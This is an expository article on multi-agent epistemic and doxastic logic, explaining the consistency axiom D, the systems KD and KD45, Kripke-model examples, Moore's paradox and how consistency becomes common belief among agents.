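# Consistent belief in multi-agent epistemic logic: the axiom D, the systems KD and KD45, and whether agents can hold inconsistent beliefs

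## Belief as an operator and the consistency axiom

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. The part concerned with belief alone is also called doxastic logic. Logicians write "agent a believes that φ" as the formula B_a φ and ask which formulas containing B_a should hold whatever the agent believes. An agent can be a person, a player in a game or a process in a computer network. Multi-agent versions have several agents, each with beliefs about the world and about what the others believe.

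Most logics of belief assume that no agent ever believes a contradiction. This assumption is called axiom D, or the consistency axiom. Philosophers and logicians disagree about whether it describes what belief is, sets a standard that beliefs ought to meet, or just makes the models easier to work with.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), logicians of the late 1940s and the 1950s, including Rudolf Carnap and Arthur Prior, noticed that talk about knowledge and belief follows regular patterns that can be set out as axioms, and a 1951 work by G. H. von Wright began the formal study. The founding text is Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which explains both notions in terms of the situations that an agent's information leaves open. In an example from Jago (2006), someone who has not yet checked the weather has two situations open to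 her, a rainy one and a dry one. When she looks out of the window and sees rain, she can rule out the dry one, so knowing more leaves her with fewer open situations.

### The language and its models

The language starts from a stock of atomic sentences p, q and so on ("it is raining", "the window is closed") and a finite set of agents. One line gives the grammar:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | (φ ∧ φ) | B_a φ

Every atom is a formula, and if φ and ψ are formulas, so are ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, and B_a φ for any agent a. "Or" and "if … then" are abbreviations. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as p ∧ ¬p, and ⊤ for its negation. Belief operators can be nested. For example, B_a B_b p means that a believes that b believes p.

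The formula ¬B_a p means only that a does not believe p, whereas B_a ¬p means that she believes p is false. If she has no view on p, both ¬B_a p and ¬B_a ¬p are true. Logicians often read ¬B_a ¬φ as "a considers φ possible", since nothing she believes excludes φ.

A Kripke model, named after the American logician Saul Kripke, has three parts: a non-empty set of possible worlds, a list of which atoms are true at each world, and for each agent a an accessibility relation R_a between worlds. It helps to picture the relation as arrows. An arrow for a from world w to world v means that v is compatible with everything a believes at w. The truth clause for belief is then:

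B_a φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that w R_a v.

An agent's arrows can differ from world to world, so the agent can have different beliefs in different worlds. This is how the model represents one agent's uncertainty about another's beliefs. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with knowledge, which obeys the same clause. Alice and Bob have a job interview at noon. Ten minutes before, each knows whether he or she will be on time, but not whether the other will. Suppose both will be on time. From the actual world, Bob's arrows lead to that world and to one where Alice is late. In the actual world Alice knows that she will be on time, and in the other she knows that she will be late. So Bob knows that Alice knows whether she will be on time, though he doesn't know whether she will be.

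### The axioms and their conditions on accessibility

Propositional tautologies, modus ponens, axiom K and the rule of necessitation hold in every Kripke model, whatever its arrows. Together they form the basic modal logic, also called K. Each further axiom is optional and corresponds to a condition on the arrows. In *Normal modal logic*, Baltag and Renne (2016) allow the optional axioms to hold for some agents and not others, so a logic can require Ann's beliefs to be consistent but not Bob's.

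| Name | In symbols | In words | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B_a(φ → ψ) → (B_a φ → B_a ψ) | If a believes an implication and its "if" part, she believes its "then" part | None |
| D | B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ | If a believes φ, she does not also believe its negation | Serial: every world has at least one accessible world |
| T | B_a φ → φ | Whatever a believes is true | Reflexive: every world is accessible from itself |
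| 4 | B_a φ → B_a B_a φ | If a believes something, she believes that she believes it | Transitive: if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w |
| 5 | ¬B_a φ → B_a ¬B_a φ | If a does not believe something, she believes that she does not | Euclidean: if v and u are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v |
| Necessitation | From a theorem φ, infer B_a φ | Every agent believes every theorem | None |

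D corresponds to seriality, the condition that every world has an accessible world. Suppose this condition holds and a believes φ at w. Then φ is true at every world accessible from w, and there is at least one such world, say v. Since φ is true at v, ¬φ is false there, so a does not believe ¬φ at w. Now suppose instead that w has no accessible world. Then φ and ¬φ are both vacuously true at every world accessible from w, so a believes both at w and D fails.

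Similar reasoning applies to the introspection axioms. For axiom 5, suppose a does not believe φ at w. Then φ is false at some world u accessible from w. If the relation is Euclidean, u is accessible from every world that a can reach from w, so she does not believe φ at any of those worlds. Therefore, at w she believes that she does not believe φ.

D also appears in a shorter form, ¬B_a ⊥, which means that the agent does not believe a contradiction. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues take this as the axiom and note that the version in the table gives an equivalent system. This is because a contradiction is false at every world in a model, so B_a ⊥ can be true only at a world with no arrows leaving it. Those are exactly the worlds where the agent believes both a sentence and its negation.

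By necessitation, agents believe every theorem, meaning every formula provable in the logic, but not necessarily every truth. This is a strong idealisation, and so is K. As van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out, an agent who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar must, by K, know what day of the week July 26, 5018 will be. Logicians call this logical omniscience. D is a different kind of idealisation, because K, 4, 5 and necessitation all give the agent further beliefs, while D by itself gives her none and only forbids her from believing both a formula and its negation.

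### Where the letter D comes from

The letter D comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in which O φ is read "it is obligatory that φ". Von Wright launched this field too, in the same year, 1951, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic*. His first system applied "obligatory" to types of action, but others, including Hintikka in 1957, soon applied it to whole sentences, which made it an operator of the same kind as B_a. Logicians often call the resulting standard system "D", for "Deontic", or "KD", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*. Its characteristic axiom, called "No Conflicts", is O φ → ¬O ¬φ, which means that if something is obligatory, its opposite is not. "Permitted" in this logic means "not obligatory not to", so the axiom also means that whatever is obligatory is permitted.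 The accessible worlds are the acceptable ones, where everyone meets every obligation, and seriality means that there is always at least one.

In standard deontic logic, two conflicting obligations are equivalent to a single obligation to bring about a contradiction. This is hard to accept. Someone who has promised the same evening to two friends has conflicting obligations, but no obligation to be in two places at once. Deontic logics that allow such conflicts now routinely avoid this equivalence. The standard logic of belief has the same problem, since it implies that anyone with a pair of conflicting beliefs also believes a contradiction.

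### The systems, and why belief keeps D without T

The names of the systems list their axioms. KD is K plus D, K45 is K plus both introspection axioms, and KD45 has all three. S5 is an exception, being K with T, 4 and 5. A subscript gives the number of agents, so KD45_n is KD45 for n agents, each with her own operator and accessibility relation. Caie states in *Doxastic Logic* that, for one agent, a formula is a theorem of KD45 if and only if it is true at every world of every model whose accessibility relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean. The corresponding result for KD requires only seriality.

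S5 is the traditional logic of knowledge and KD45 the traditional logic of belief. S5 includes T, which suits knowledge because nobody can know something false. KD45 omits T because people often believe false things, and even Caie's idealised believer is allowed to be wrong. But T also guarantees consistency, since an agent whose beliefs are all true cannot believe both φ and ¬φ. In terms of accessibility, a world that is accessible from itself has at least one accessible world, so every reflexive relation is serial, and any logic with T also has D. Without T, nothing in K, 4 or 5 prevents contradictory beliefs, so logicians who want consistent believers have to add D as a separate axiom, and this is the usual practice. The condition stated in *Subjective Knowledge and Reasoning about Agents in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) is typical: believed statements "need not be true but must be internally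 consistent".

*Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* describes the literature as taking belief to satisfy either K45 or KD45, which leaves D optional. Hintikka rejected negative introspection for knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his logic of belief closest to KD4, which has D and positive introspection but lacks negative introspection (axiom 5). The match is approximate because his semantics was not quite Kripke's.

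### A false belief and an inconsistent one

A model with two worlds can show the difference between being wrong and being inconsistent. Let p be "it is raining", and suppose p is false at the actual world w and true at world v. Ann has exactly two arrows, one from w to v and one from v to itself.

At w, the only world compatible with what Ann believes is v, where it is raining. So B_a p is true at w while p is false, and T fails. Every world has an arrow leaving it, so D holds, and at w Ann believes that it is raining and does not believe that it isn't. The relation is also transitive and Euclidean, which makes this a KD45 model. Ann believes p at v as well, so at w she believes that she believes it. Since p is true at v, she also believes at w that her belief is correct. A second agent, Bob, has one arrow from each world to itself, so at w he correctly believes that it is not raining and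 that Ann believes it is.

An announcement that it is not raining removes v. Only w is left, and it is a dead-end world because no arrow for Ann leaves it. Ann now believes p, since p is true at all the worlds accessible to her because there are none. For the same reason, she believes ¬p, p ∧ ¬p, and every other formula in the language, including both that she believes p and that she does not.

A real person who holds two conflicting opinions about the weather does not thereby believe that the moon is made of cheese, but standard models cannot represent such a person. In these models, Ann's beliefs are either consistent or include everything. The truth clause for belief builds in the classical rule of explosion, by which everything follows from a contradiction. K45 allows the one-world model with no arrows, because an empty relation is trivially transitive and Euclidean. D is the only axiom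 of KD45 that excludes this model.

For a single agent in K45, KD45 or S5, a situation is completely described by the facts and the set of factual possibilities she leaves open. If the only atom is p, "it is raining", there are two ways the facts can be and four sets she might leave open: rain only, no rain only, both, or neither. That makes eight situations, and the general formulas in *Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics* (2013) give eight for K45, six for KD45 and four for S5. D removes the two in which the agent leaves nothing open. T removes these and the two in which she has a false belief. However many atoms there are, D rules out only the empty set of possibilities, which with ten atoms is one set out of 2^1024.

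By that count D requires very little. How much it requires of real believers depends on what the models are for. Caie distinguishes three views of doxastic logic, on which it may describe the beliefs of actual agents, study idealised agents, or state what an agent's beliefs ought to be like if she is to be rational. On the idealising view, Caie sees no real question of whether KD45 is the right logic, since one can study believers who are consistent and others who may not be, and neither idealisation is much more important than the other. This seems right, but it doesn't settle the question for the other two views. If the models are meant to fit every possible believer, then one person who holds contradictory beliefs refutes D. If D is a norm, as in the debate over rational belief to which Hintikka's defence of consistency belongs, such a person is not a counterexample, but one still has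 to argue that she is being irrational.

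## What the axiom demands of a single agent

What D rules out depends on the axioms that accompany it. Combined with one plausible set of axioms about knowledge, it rules out false beliefs altogether. Because this section concerns a single agent, Bφ stands for B_a φ.

### Two forms of the axiom

The pair form of D, Bφ → ¬B¬φ, and the short form, ¬B⊥, are equivalent in every normal modal logic, that is, every logic that contains K and its rules. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) uses a third equivalent form, ¬B(φ ∧ ¬φ). The earlier discussion of dead-end worlds explained the equivalence in terms of models, and a proof from the axioms also shows what it depends on.

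Suppose the agent believes both φ and ¬φ, so Bφ and B¬φ hold. The formula φ → (¬φ → (φ ∧ ¬φ)) is a tautology, so by necessitation she believes it. Applying axiom K once gives B(¬φ → (φ ∧ ¬φ)), and applying it again gives B(φ ∧ ¬φ). Moving from two separate beliefs to belief in their conjunction is called agglomeration. Since (φ ∧ ¬φ) → ⊥ is also a tautology, she believes ⊥, again by necessitation and K.

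Now suppose that she believes ⊥. For any formula φ, both ⊥ → φ and ⊥ → ¬φ are tautologies (the principle of explosion), so necessitation and the axiom K give Bφ and B¬φ. Adding a single instance of D to the system K, such as the one for p, is therefore enough to derive all the others.

In a logic without agglomeration the two forms separate, because an agent could then believe φ and believe ¬φ without believing any contradiction.

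### What D leaves open

D does not require an agent's beliefs to be true, as Ann's case showed, or that she have an opinion on every question. If she believes neither φ nor ¬φ, she still satisfies D. The converse axiom, ¬B¬φ → Bφ, would require her to believe one or the other. It holds when at most one world is accessible from each world.

D doesn't require Ann to notice the consequences of her beliefs either. Suppose she believes that the match is off if it rains, that it is raining, and that the match is on. None of these beliefs is the negation of another, so the pair form of D alone permits them. K adds the belief that the match is off, which together with her belief that the match is on violates D. In general, if a contradiction follows from finitely many of her beliefs, however long the derivation, then she believes their conjunction by agglomeration and ⊥ by K and necessitation, so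 D fails. The extra beliefs all come from K and necessitation, as Caie sets out, so someone who finds D too severe for ordinary people with scattered opinions may really be objecting to K.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

In any logic with K and axiom 5, the following formula is a theorem:

B(Bφ → φ)

By axiom 5, the agent believes that if she believes φ, then φ is true. Rieger points out in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic* (2015) that this does not require 4 or D. If she believes φ, then she also believes Bφ → φ, which follows from φ. If she does not believe φ, then by axiom 5 she believes ¬Bφ, and Bφ → φ follows from that as well, because an implication with a false "if" part is true. In the models, the Euclidean condition makes every accessible world accessible from itself (take v and u in the condition to be the same world). So at each world she considers possible,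 everything she believes there is true there.

The logician Raymond Smullyan called such an agent conceited. Rieger thinks the conceit counts against axiom 5, since the ideal agent is fallible and ought to be aware of it. Rieger also discusses an objection from Milne, who holds that a logic of belief should oblige an agent to believe only what the logic itself proves. KD45 fails this test because it proves B(Bφ → φ) but not Bφ → φ.

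Now let φ be ⊥. The theorem becomes B(B⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to B¬B⊥, so the agent believes that she is consistent. The derivation made no use of D. A K45 agent therefore believes in her own consistency even when she is inconsistent. At a dead-end world she believes that she is consistent and also that she is not, since there she believes everything. Her confidence is therefore no evidence that D holds of her. (Such confidence causes worse trouble in languages whose sentences can refer to themselves.)

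Axioms 4 and 5 guarantee that she has beliefs about her own beliefs. Whether these are correct is a separate question with two parts. One is the principle BBφ → Bφ, that if she believes she has a belief, she has it. This follows from B(Bφ → φ) by one application of K, so it already holds in K45. Rieger derives it from 5 together with D, but D is unnecessary. He also states mistakenly that the principle implies D. At a dead-end world, where the agent believes everything, the principle is true but D is false.

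The other part is B¬Bφ → ¬Bφ, that if she believes she lacks a belief, she does lack it. This needs D. Suppose that B¬Bφ holds but she also believes φ. By axiom 4 she then believes both Bφ and ¬Bφ, which D rules out. The principle fails at a dead-end world, where she believes φ and also believes that she doesn't. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada 2026) lists reduction rules for K45 in which BBφ is equivalent to Bφ, whereas B¬Bφ is equivalent to ¬Bφ ∨ B⊥. So an introspective agent who believes she lacks a belief is right unless her beliefs are inconsistent.

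### The shape of the models

In a KD45 model for one agent, let C be the set of worlds accessible from a world w. Because the accessibility relation is serial, C is not empty. Because it is Euclidean, every world in C is accessible from every world in C, including itself, so C is a cluster. Because it is transitive, no world outside C is accessible from a world in C.

If the world w belongs to this cluster, everything the agent believes at w is true, and S5 would allow the same situation. If w lies outside it, the facts at w can differ from those at every world she considers possible, so she can be wrong. In Ann's model, the rainy world v was a cluster of one and the dry world w lay outside it. Holliday and Icard, in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, call KD45 models "quasi-partitions", since an S5 relation divides all the worlds into separate clusters, while a KD45 relation can leave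 some worlds outside every cluster.

K45 allows only one more case, in which C is empty and w is a dead end. No arrow in a K45 model can lead to a dead end, because any accessible world is accessible from itself. An agent in K45 can therefore have inconsistent beliefs but can never consider it possible that she does.

The agent has the same accessible worlds at every world in C as she has at w, so she has the same beliefs there too. For a single introspective agent, every formula is therefore equivalent in K45 to one without nested belief operators, as Holliday and Icard note in using a normal form that goes back to Carnap. This no longer holds when there is a second agent.

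### "It is raining, and I do not believe it"

G. E. Moore observed that there is something wrong with believing a sentence like "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though the sentence could easily be true. In symbols it is p ∧ ¬Bp. Hintikka gave a chapter of *Knowledge and Belief* to such sentences. In KD4, the logic closest to his, no agent can believe one:

1. Suppose B(p ∧ ¬Bp).
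2. Then she believes each half: Bp and B¬Bp.
3. By axiom 4, Bp gives BBp.
4. She now believes both Bp and ¬Bp, which D forbids.

Without D the proof stops at line 4, and an agent at a dead-end world believes the Moore sentence. Without axiom 4 it stops at line 2, and Yamada gives a two-world model in which the agent believes the sentence. Each world is accessible only from the other, and p is true only at the second. At the first world the agent believes p, because p is true at the only world she considers possible. She does not believe p at the second world, so at the first she also believes that she does not believe p. Her beliefs are consistent, but this belief about herself is false. Replacing axiom 4 with axiom 5 does not rule out belief in the Moore sentence, since Yamada also has a three-world KD5 model in which the agent believes it.

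A related sentence is "it is raining and I believe that it is not", or p ∧ B¬p. Rieger shows that any KD agent who believes this also believes the original, p ∧ ¬Bp. By necessitation she believes D itself, so from her belief that she believes ¬p she concludes that she does not believe p. A logic that blocks belief in the original sentence therefore also blocks belief in the related one, but the converse fails. Adding BBφ → Bφ to KD blocks only belief in the related sentence, which is what Green and Williams objected to in an earlier solution by Jane Heal.

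Rieger is not satisfied with the four-line proof as an explanation of what is wrong with believing a Moore sentence. Such a belief seems irrational, whereas failing to notice one's own beliefs seems more like having bad eyesight. He therefore looks for the weakest addition to KD that excludes Moorean beliefs, and finds B¬Bφ → ¬Bφ. This principle makes line 2 impossible, because B¬Bp gives ¬Bp, which contradicts Bp. Rieger defends the principle without appealing to introspection. A Moore sentence can be true, but not while the agent believes it, because she then believes p. Anyone who believes one must therefore have a false belief. Rieger proves that a logic extending KD excludes all beliefs of this self-defeating kind if and only if it contains B¬Bφ → ¬Bφ.

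This seems a better explanation than one from introspection, and it explains D as well, because a person who believes both φ and ¬φ is also certain to be wrong about something. But it rests on the assumption that a guaranteed error is always irrational, which some philosophers reject.

### Which formulas an agent cannot believe

Yamada generalises the question and uses "unbelievable" as a technical term. A formula φ is unbelievable in a logic if Bφ is false at every world of every model for that logic.

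An agent can believe any formula in K, but in KD it can believe any formula except a contradiction. K allows belief in contradictions because an agent believes every formula at a world with no outgoing arrows. For KD, if φ is true at some world w of a serial model, we can add a new world whose only arrow leads to w. The larger model is still serial, and at the new world the agent believes φ. This construction doesn't work for KD4, because transitivity would require the new world to have arrows to every world accessible from w as well, and φ might be false at some of them.

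D by itself excludes a belief only if its content is contradictory. Milne counts this in favour of KD, arguing that a logic should not stop anyone from believing something consistent. Rieger counts it against KD, because a rational agent should not believe Moore sentences even though they are consistent.

In KD45 a formula φ is unbelievable exactly when it is equivalent to the Moore sentence φ ∧ ¬Bφ, that is, when φ implies that the agent does not believe it. If she can never believe φ, then ¬Bφ is true at every world, so φ implies it. Conversely, if she believes φ at some world w, then by D there is a world v accessible from w, and φ is true at v. By axiom 4 she also believes φ at v, so φ does not imply ¬Bφ. The proof does not use axiom 5, so the result also holds in KD4.

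Yamada shows that a disjunction of two Moore sentences, (p ∧ ¬Bp) ∨ (q ∧ ¬Bq), is believable. Suppose Ann feels a draught and concludes that either the window or the door is open, but has no idea which. She considers two worlds possible, one with only the window open and one with only the door open. In each world, something is true that she does not believe. She can therefore consistently believe that either the window is open and she does not believe it is, or the door is open and she does not believe it is.

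A KD45 agent can admit to ignorance in this way, but on the usual semantics she cannot believe that some of her beliefs are false. Steinsvold (2020), in *Some Formal Semantics for Epistemic Modesty*, starts from the idea that people make so many mistakes that it is rational to believe some of one's own rational beliefs are false. With quantifiers over propositions, this is written B∃p(Bp ∧ ¬p), the formula that Dekker (2024) takes up in *KD45 with Propositional Quantifiers*. It is inconsistent with KD45 on the usual semantics because all the agent's beliefs are true at every world she considers possible. "Some belief of mine is false" is therefore false at all of those worlds, and D guarantees that there is at least one. Steinsvold keeps KD45 and offers two other semantics, one that reinterprets the quantifiers and one that uses topological models. Dekker has since proved that a single axiom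 system is sound and complete for both, so they validate the same formulas.

Dropping axiom 5 allows a consistent agent to be modest in this sense, whereas dropping D would not help much, because in K45 only an inconsistent agent could be modest. Consider a model whose worlds are the natural numbers, with arrows from each number to all the larger ones. This relation is serial and transitive, so the agent is consistent and has positive introspection. At every world she falsely believes that the actual world is one of the later ones. Since she has a false belief at every world, she also believes at every world that she has one. The obstacle to modesty in KD45 is therefore the conceit that comes with axiom 5.

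### When belief collapses into knowledge

Many logics combine belief with knowledge. Write Kφ for "the agent knows that φ", where K is now an operator and not the axiom of that name. Four assumptions look reasonable:

- Knowledge obeys S5. In particular, if she does not know φ, she knows that she does not: ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ.
- Belief obeys KD45.
- Whatever she knows, she believes: Kφ → Bφ.
- Whatever she believes, she believes that she knows: Bφ → BKφ.

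Together they make false belief impossible. *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (Halpern, 1996) traces the following argument to the philosopher Wolfgang Lenzen in 1978.

1. Suppose that she believes φ but does not know it: Bφ and ¬Kφ.
2. From Bφ, the fourth assumption gives BKφ.
3. From ¬Kφ, the first assumption gives K¬Kφ.
4. From K¬Kφ, the third assumption gives B¬Kφ.
5. She believes Kφ and believes ¬Kφ, which D forbids.

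So Bφ implies Kφ. The third assumption is the converse, so belief and knowledge are the same thing. Since whatever the agent knows is true, whatever she believes is true too. The proof uses D at line 5 and, as Halpern notes, needs nothing else from KD45.

Giving up D would block line 5, but an agent could then be wrong only by having inconsistent beliefs. If she had even one belief that fell short of knowledge, BKφ and B¬Kφ would both hold, and by agglomeration and explosion she would believe every formula. Unsurprisingly, the best-known responses all keep D and give up something else.

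Lenzen gives up S5 for knowledge. In the logics he considers, knowledge still implies truth and is positively introspective, but an agent can fail to know something without knowing that she fails to know it. This blocks line 3. Ann's case shows why that step is doubtful. She is sure that it is raining and takes herself to know it. She doesn't know it, because it isn't raining, but she is in no position to know that she doesn't. Few philosophers now accept negative introspection for knowledge.

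Robert Stalnaker also rejects it, and gets much more from the remaining assumptions. As set out in *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, his system has S4 for knowledge (K, T and 4), the third and fourth assumptions above, and two axioms by which the agent knows what she believes and what she does not believe. D is the only axiom about belief alone, and the rest of KD45 follows as theorems. The central result is that belief is definable from knowledge:

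Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ

An agent believes φ exactly when, for all she knows, she knows φ (Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ). If she believes φ, she believes that she knows φ, so by D she does not believe ¬Kφ. Since she believes whatever she knows, she does not know ¬Kφ either. Conversely, if for all she knows she knows φ, then for all she knows she believes φ, because knowing φ implies believing it. If she did not believe φ, she would know that she did not, so she does believe it. In S5, negative introspection for knowledge makes ¬K¬Kφ equivalent to Kφ, so belief again collapses into knowledge.

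With belief defined this way, D becomes a principle about knowledge, ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ. Adding it to S4 gives S4.2, the logic of knowledge in Stalnaker's system. The principle means that if, for all an agent knows, she knows φ, then she knows that she does not know ¬φ.

*Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* also covers the case where knowledge loses positive introspection as well. Under Stalnaker's own axioms, the logic of belief is still KD45. If one keeps only T and the translated form of D for knowledge, and defines Bφ as ¬K¬Kφ, D still holds for belief, but agglomeration and both introspection axioms fail. The agent still cannot believe a Moore sentence, which agrees with Rieger's finding that the paradox requires less than positive introspection.

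Frans Voorbraak drops the third assumption, that knowledge implies belief, in *The logic of objective knowledge and rational belief* (1990). His "objective" knowledge is not a kind of belief, and in his combined systems, as Halpern describes them, the implication holds in general only for formulas about the agent's own beliefs. In the models, the agent's information may rule out some of the worlds that fit her beliefs.

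Halpern instead restricts the same assumption to formulas without modal operators. He notes that philosophers' arguments for Kφ → Bφ concern plain facts such as the weather, while line 4 of the proof applies it to ¬Kφ, a statement about the agent's own knowledge, and it is far from clear what would justify her in believing that. He then constructs a logic in which all the other assumptions hold. A model consists of a non-empty set W of worlds that fit the agent's information and a non-empty subset W′ of worlds that fit her beliefs. Her beliefs about her own knowledge depend only on the worlds in W′, so she takes herself to know whatever she believes. Suppose W has a dry world and a rainy one, and W′ has only the rainy one. At the dry world she wrongly believes that it is raining and believes that she knows it. She also knows that she does not know it, since her information leaves the dry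 world open, but she does not believe that she does not know it. This combination is odd but consistent, and D holds because W′ is not empty.

Halpern himself favours keeping Kφ → Bφ in full and dropping Bφ → BKφ over the restriction, because he expects this option to be the most useful in applications. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann had done this in 1988. The 2025 system of van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, designed for distributed computing, also omits Bφ → BKφ and has S5 for knowledge, KD45 for belief and Kφ → Bφ.

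The best response depends partly on the kind of belief in question. Stalnaker's belief is close to subjective certainty, and a person who is certain that it is raining will normally also think that she knows it. For that notion, the fourth assumption, Bφ → BKφ, is hard to deny, and negative introspection for knowledge is the natural assumption to drop. Ordinary belief is often weaker. Someone who believes that her train will be on time may admit that she doesn't know it, so Bφ → BKφ is implausible for belief of that sort.

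## Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

Nested belief operators are redundant for a single introspective agent, but not for two or more agents. Yamada notes that in KD45, B_a B_a p reduces to B_a p, but B_a B_b p does not reduce in this way. For example, Ann's and Bob's own beliefs about whether it is raining do not determine whether Ann believes that Bob believes it is raining.

Each axiom of KD45_n contains only one agent's operator, and the corresponding frame condition restricts only that agent's accessibility relation. So any serial, transitive and Euclidean relation for Ann can be combined with any such relation for Bob on the same worlds. Ann's belief about the weather doesn't constrain Bob's belief about it, or what she believes he believes.

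The introspection axioms, 4 and 5, matter little for reasoning about other agents' beliefs. *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?* (Ding and Holliday, 2019) proves that adding them to the multi-agent version of K or KD produces no new theorems that alternate between agents. In such formulas, for example B_a B_b B_a p, no operator applies directly to a belief of the same agent. The result does not hold for knowledge, where the logic also has axiom T.

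D, by contrast, produces new alternating theorems. One is B_a B_b φ → ¬B_a B_b ¬φ, which means that if Ann believes that Bob believes φ, she does not also believe that he believes ¬φ. D for Bob is a theorem, so by necessitation Ann believes it. If she believes that Bob believes φ, she therefore believes that he does not believe ¬φ. By D for Ann, it follows that she does not believe that he believes ¬φ.

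### Being wrong about someone else's beliefs

Let p again be "it is raining", in a model with three worlds. The actual world is w, and each agent has exactly one arrow from each world.

| World | Weather | Ann's arrow leads to | Bob's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | Rain | v | w |
| v | Rain | v | u |
| u | Dry | u | u |

Both relations are serial because each agent has exactly one arrow from every world. They are also transitive and Euclidean because each arrow leads to a world where the same agent's arrow points to that world itself.

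At u it is dry and both agents believe that it is. At v it is raining and Ann believes so, but Bob believes that it is dry, because the only world he considers possible there is u. At w Ann considers only v possible, so she believes that it is raining and that Bob believes it is dry. But Bob considers only w possible at w, so he also believes that it is raining. They therefore agree about the weather, though Ann believes that they disagree. Bob correctly believes that they agree and that Ann believes he believes it is dry.

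Ann's beliefs satisfy D. She believes p and B_b ¬p, but she does not believe ¬p herself; she only attributes that belief to Bob. Her beliefs would be inconsistent if she also believed that Bob is always right about the weather.

Suppose Ann believes that it is raining and that Bob believes it is dry, but Bob does not believe it is dry. A KD45 model needs at least three worlds to represent Ann's mistake. Ann must consider possible some rainy world where Bob believes it is dry. By D for Bob, some world is accessible to him from there, and it must be dry since he believes it is dry. By introspection, Bob has the same beliefs at the dry world, so he also believes there that it is dry. He does not believe this at the actual world, so the actual world must be a third one.

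False beliefs can be nested more deeply, as in an example from *Consistent Update Synthesis via Privatized Beliefs* (Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale, 2024). The brothers Balder, Loki and Thor are studying for an exam with a single question, whether p or ¬p. The answer is ¬p, but none of them has an opinion, and each believes that the others have none. Without Thor's knowledge, Loki lies to Balder that Thor has boasted of knowing the answer to be p. Balder seems to dismiss the story but secretly believes it, and he also gets the impression that Loki agrees with Thor. Because Thor is a boaster, Balder still has no opinion about p, but he now believes that Thor believes p, that Loki believes p, and that Loki believes that Thor believes p. These three beliefs are false, but nobody's beliefs are inconsistent. The model has separate groups of worlds for Balder's own beliefs, what he thinks Thor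 believes, what he thinks Loki believes, and what he thinks Loki thinks Thor believes.

### What an agent cannot believe about others

Some beliefs about other people remain impossible. One of Yamada's examples is "Ann believes that it is raining, but Bob doesn't believe that she does", or B_a p ∧ ¬B_b B_a p. Bob cannot believe this, for the same reason that nobody can believe the Moore sentence "it is raining, but I don't believe it". Ann can believe it, and at w in the model above she does. Yamada proves that the single-agent result carries over to KD45_n, where an agent cannot believe φ exactly when φ implies that she does not believe it. The only difference is that φ can now concern what other agents believe.

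Knowledge rules out more than belief does. For example, Bob cannot know both that it is dry and that Ann knows he thinks it might be raining. If Ann knows this about him, then it is true, and he cannot think it might be raining while knowing that it is dry. He can, however, believe both that it is dry and that Ann believes he thinks it might be raining, because he can think that Ann is wrong about him.

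Yamada also discusses the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox, a puzzle from game theory that needs D but neither introspection axiom. The puzzle is whether Ann can believe that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. To assume something, in this technical sense, is to have it as one's strongest belief, so that the worlds one considers possible are exactly the worlds where it is true. Let S be the set of worlds where Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Formally, a world x belongs to S if, at every world Ann considers possible at x, Bob does not consider x possible. Now suppose that at w Ann believes that Bob assumes S, so that at every world she considers possible there, Bob considers possible exactly the worlds in S.

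- If w is in S, D guarantees that Ann considers some world v possible. At v Bob considers every world in S possible, including w. But then w is not in S.
- If w is not in S, then at some world that Ann considers possible, Bob considers w possible. But there he considers only worlds in S possible, so w is in S.

Either way there is a contradiction, so Ann cannot have this belief. Without D she could have it, but only if no world were accessible to her, in which case she would believe everything.

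### How consistency becomes common belief

D for Bob, ¬B_b ⊥, is an axiom and therefore a theorem. By necessitation, so is B_a ¬B_b ⊥: Ann believes that Bob is consistent. Necessitation applies again to this new theorem and gives B_b B_a ¬B_b ⊥, and there is no point at which it stops applying. The same goes for every agent. So in KD45_n everyone believes that everyone is consistent, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on without end. Logicians call this common belief. In a model, φ is common belief at w if φ is true at every world that one can reach from w by following one or more arrows, whichever agents they belong to. (Common belief among KD45 agents itself satisfies D and 4 but not 5, as *Common Belief Revisited* (2026) notes.)

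Since B_a ¬B_b ⊥ is valid in KD45_n, Bob is consistent at every world Ann considers possible, so she can never believe or even suspect that he is inconsistent. Yet people do have such suspicions. If Bob tells Ann in the morning that the shop opens on Sundays and in the afternoon that it doesn't, she may wonder whether he believes both. No KD45_n model can represent her suspicion, whether or not it is justified.

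K45_n does not have this consequence. Each agent still believes that she is consistent, since B_a ¬B_a ⊥ follows from axiom 5, and by necessitation this is also common belief. But an agent can have any view about whether others are consistent. If Ann thinks that Bob is inconsistent, she also thinks that he believes he is consistent.

### Three assumptions in one axiom

Adopting D for everyone therefore amounts to assuming that the agents are consistent, that each believes the others are, and that all of this is common belief. People who find D plausible usually have only the consistency of the agents in mind. The three assumptions are different, and the model above is enough to separate them. Removing a single arrow from it leaves a K45 model in each of these cases:

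| Arrow removed | Are both consistent at w? | Does each believe the other is? | Is it common belief that both are? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob's, from w to w | No, Bob is not | Yes | Yes |
| Bob's, from v to u | Yes | No, Ann does not | No |
| Ann's, from u to u | Yes | Yes | No |

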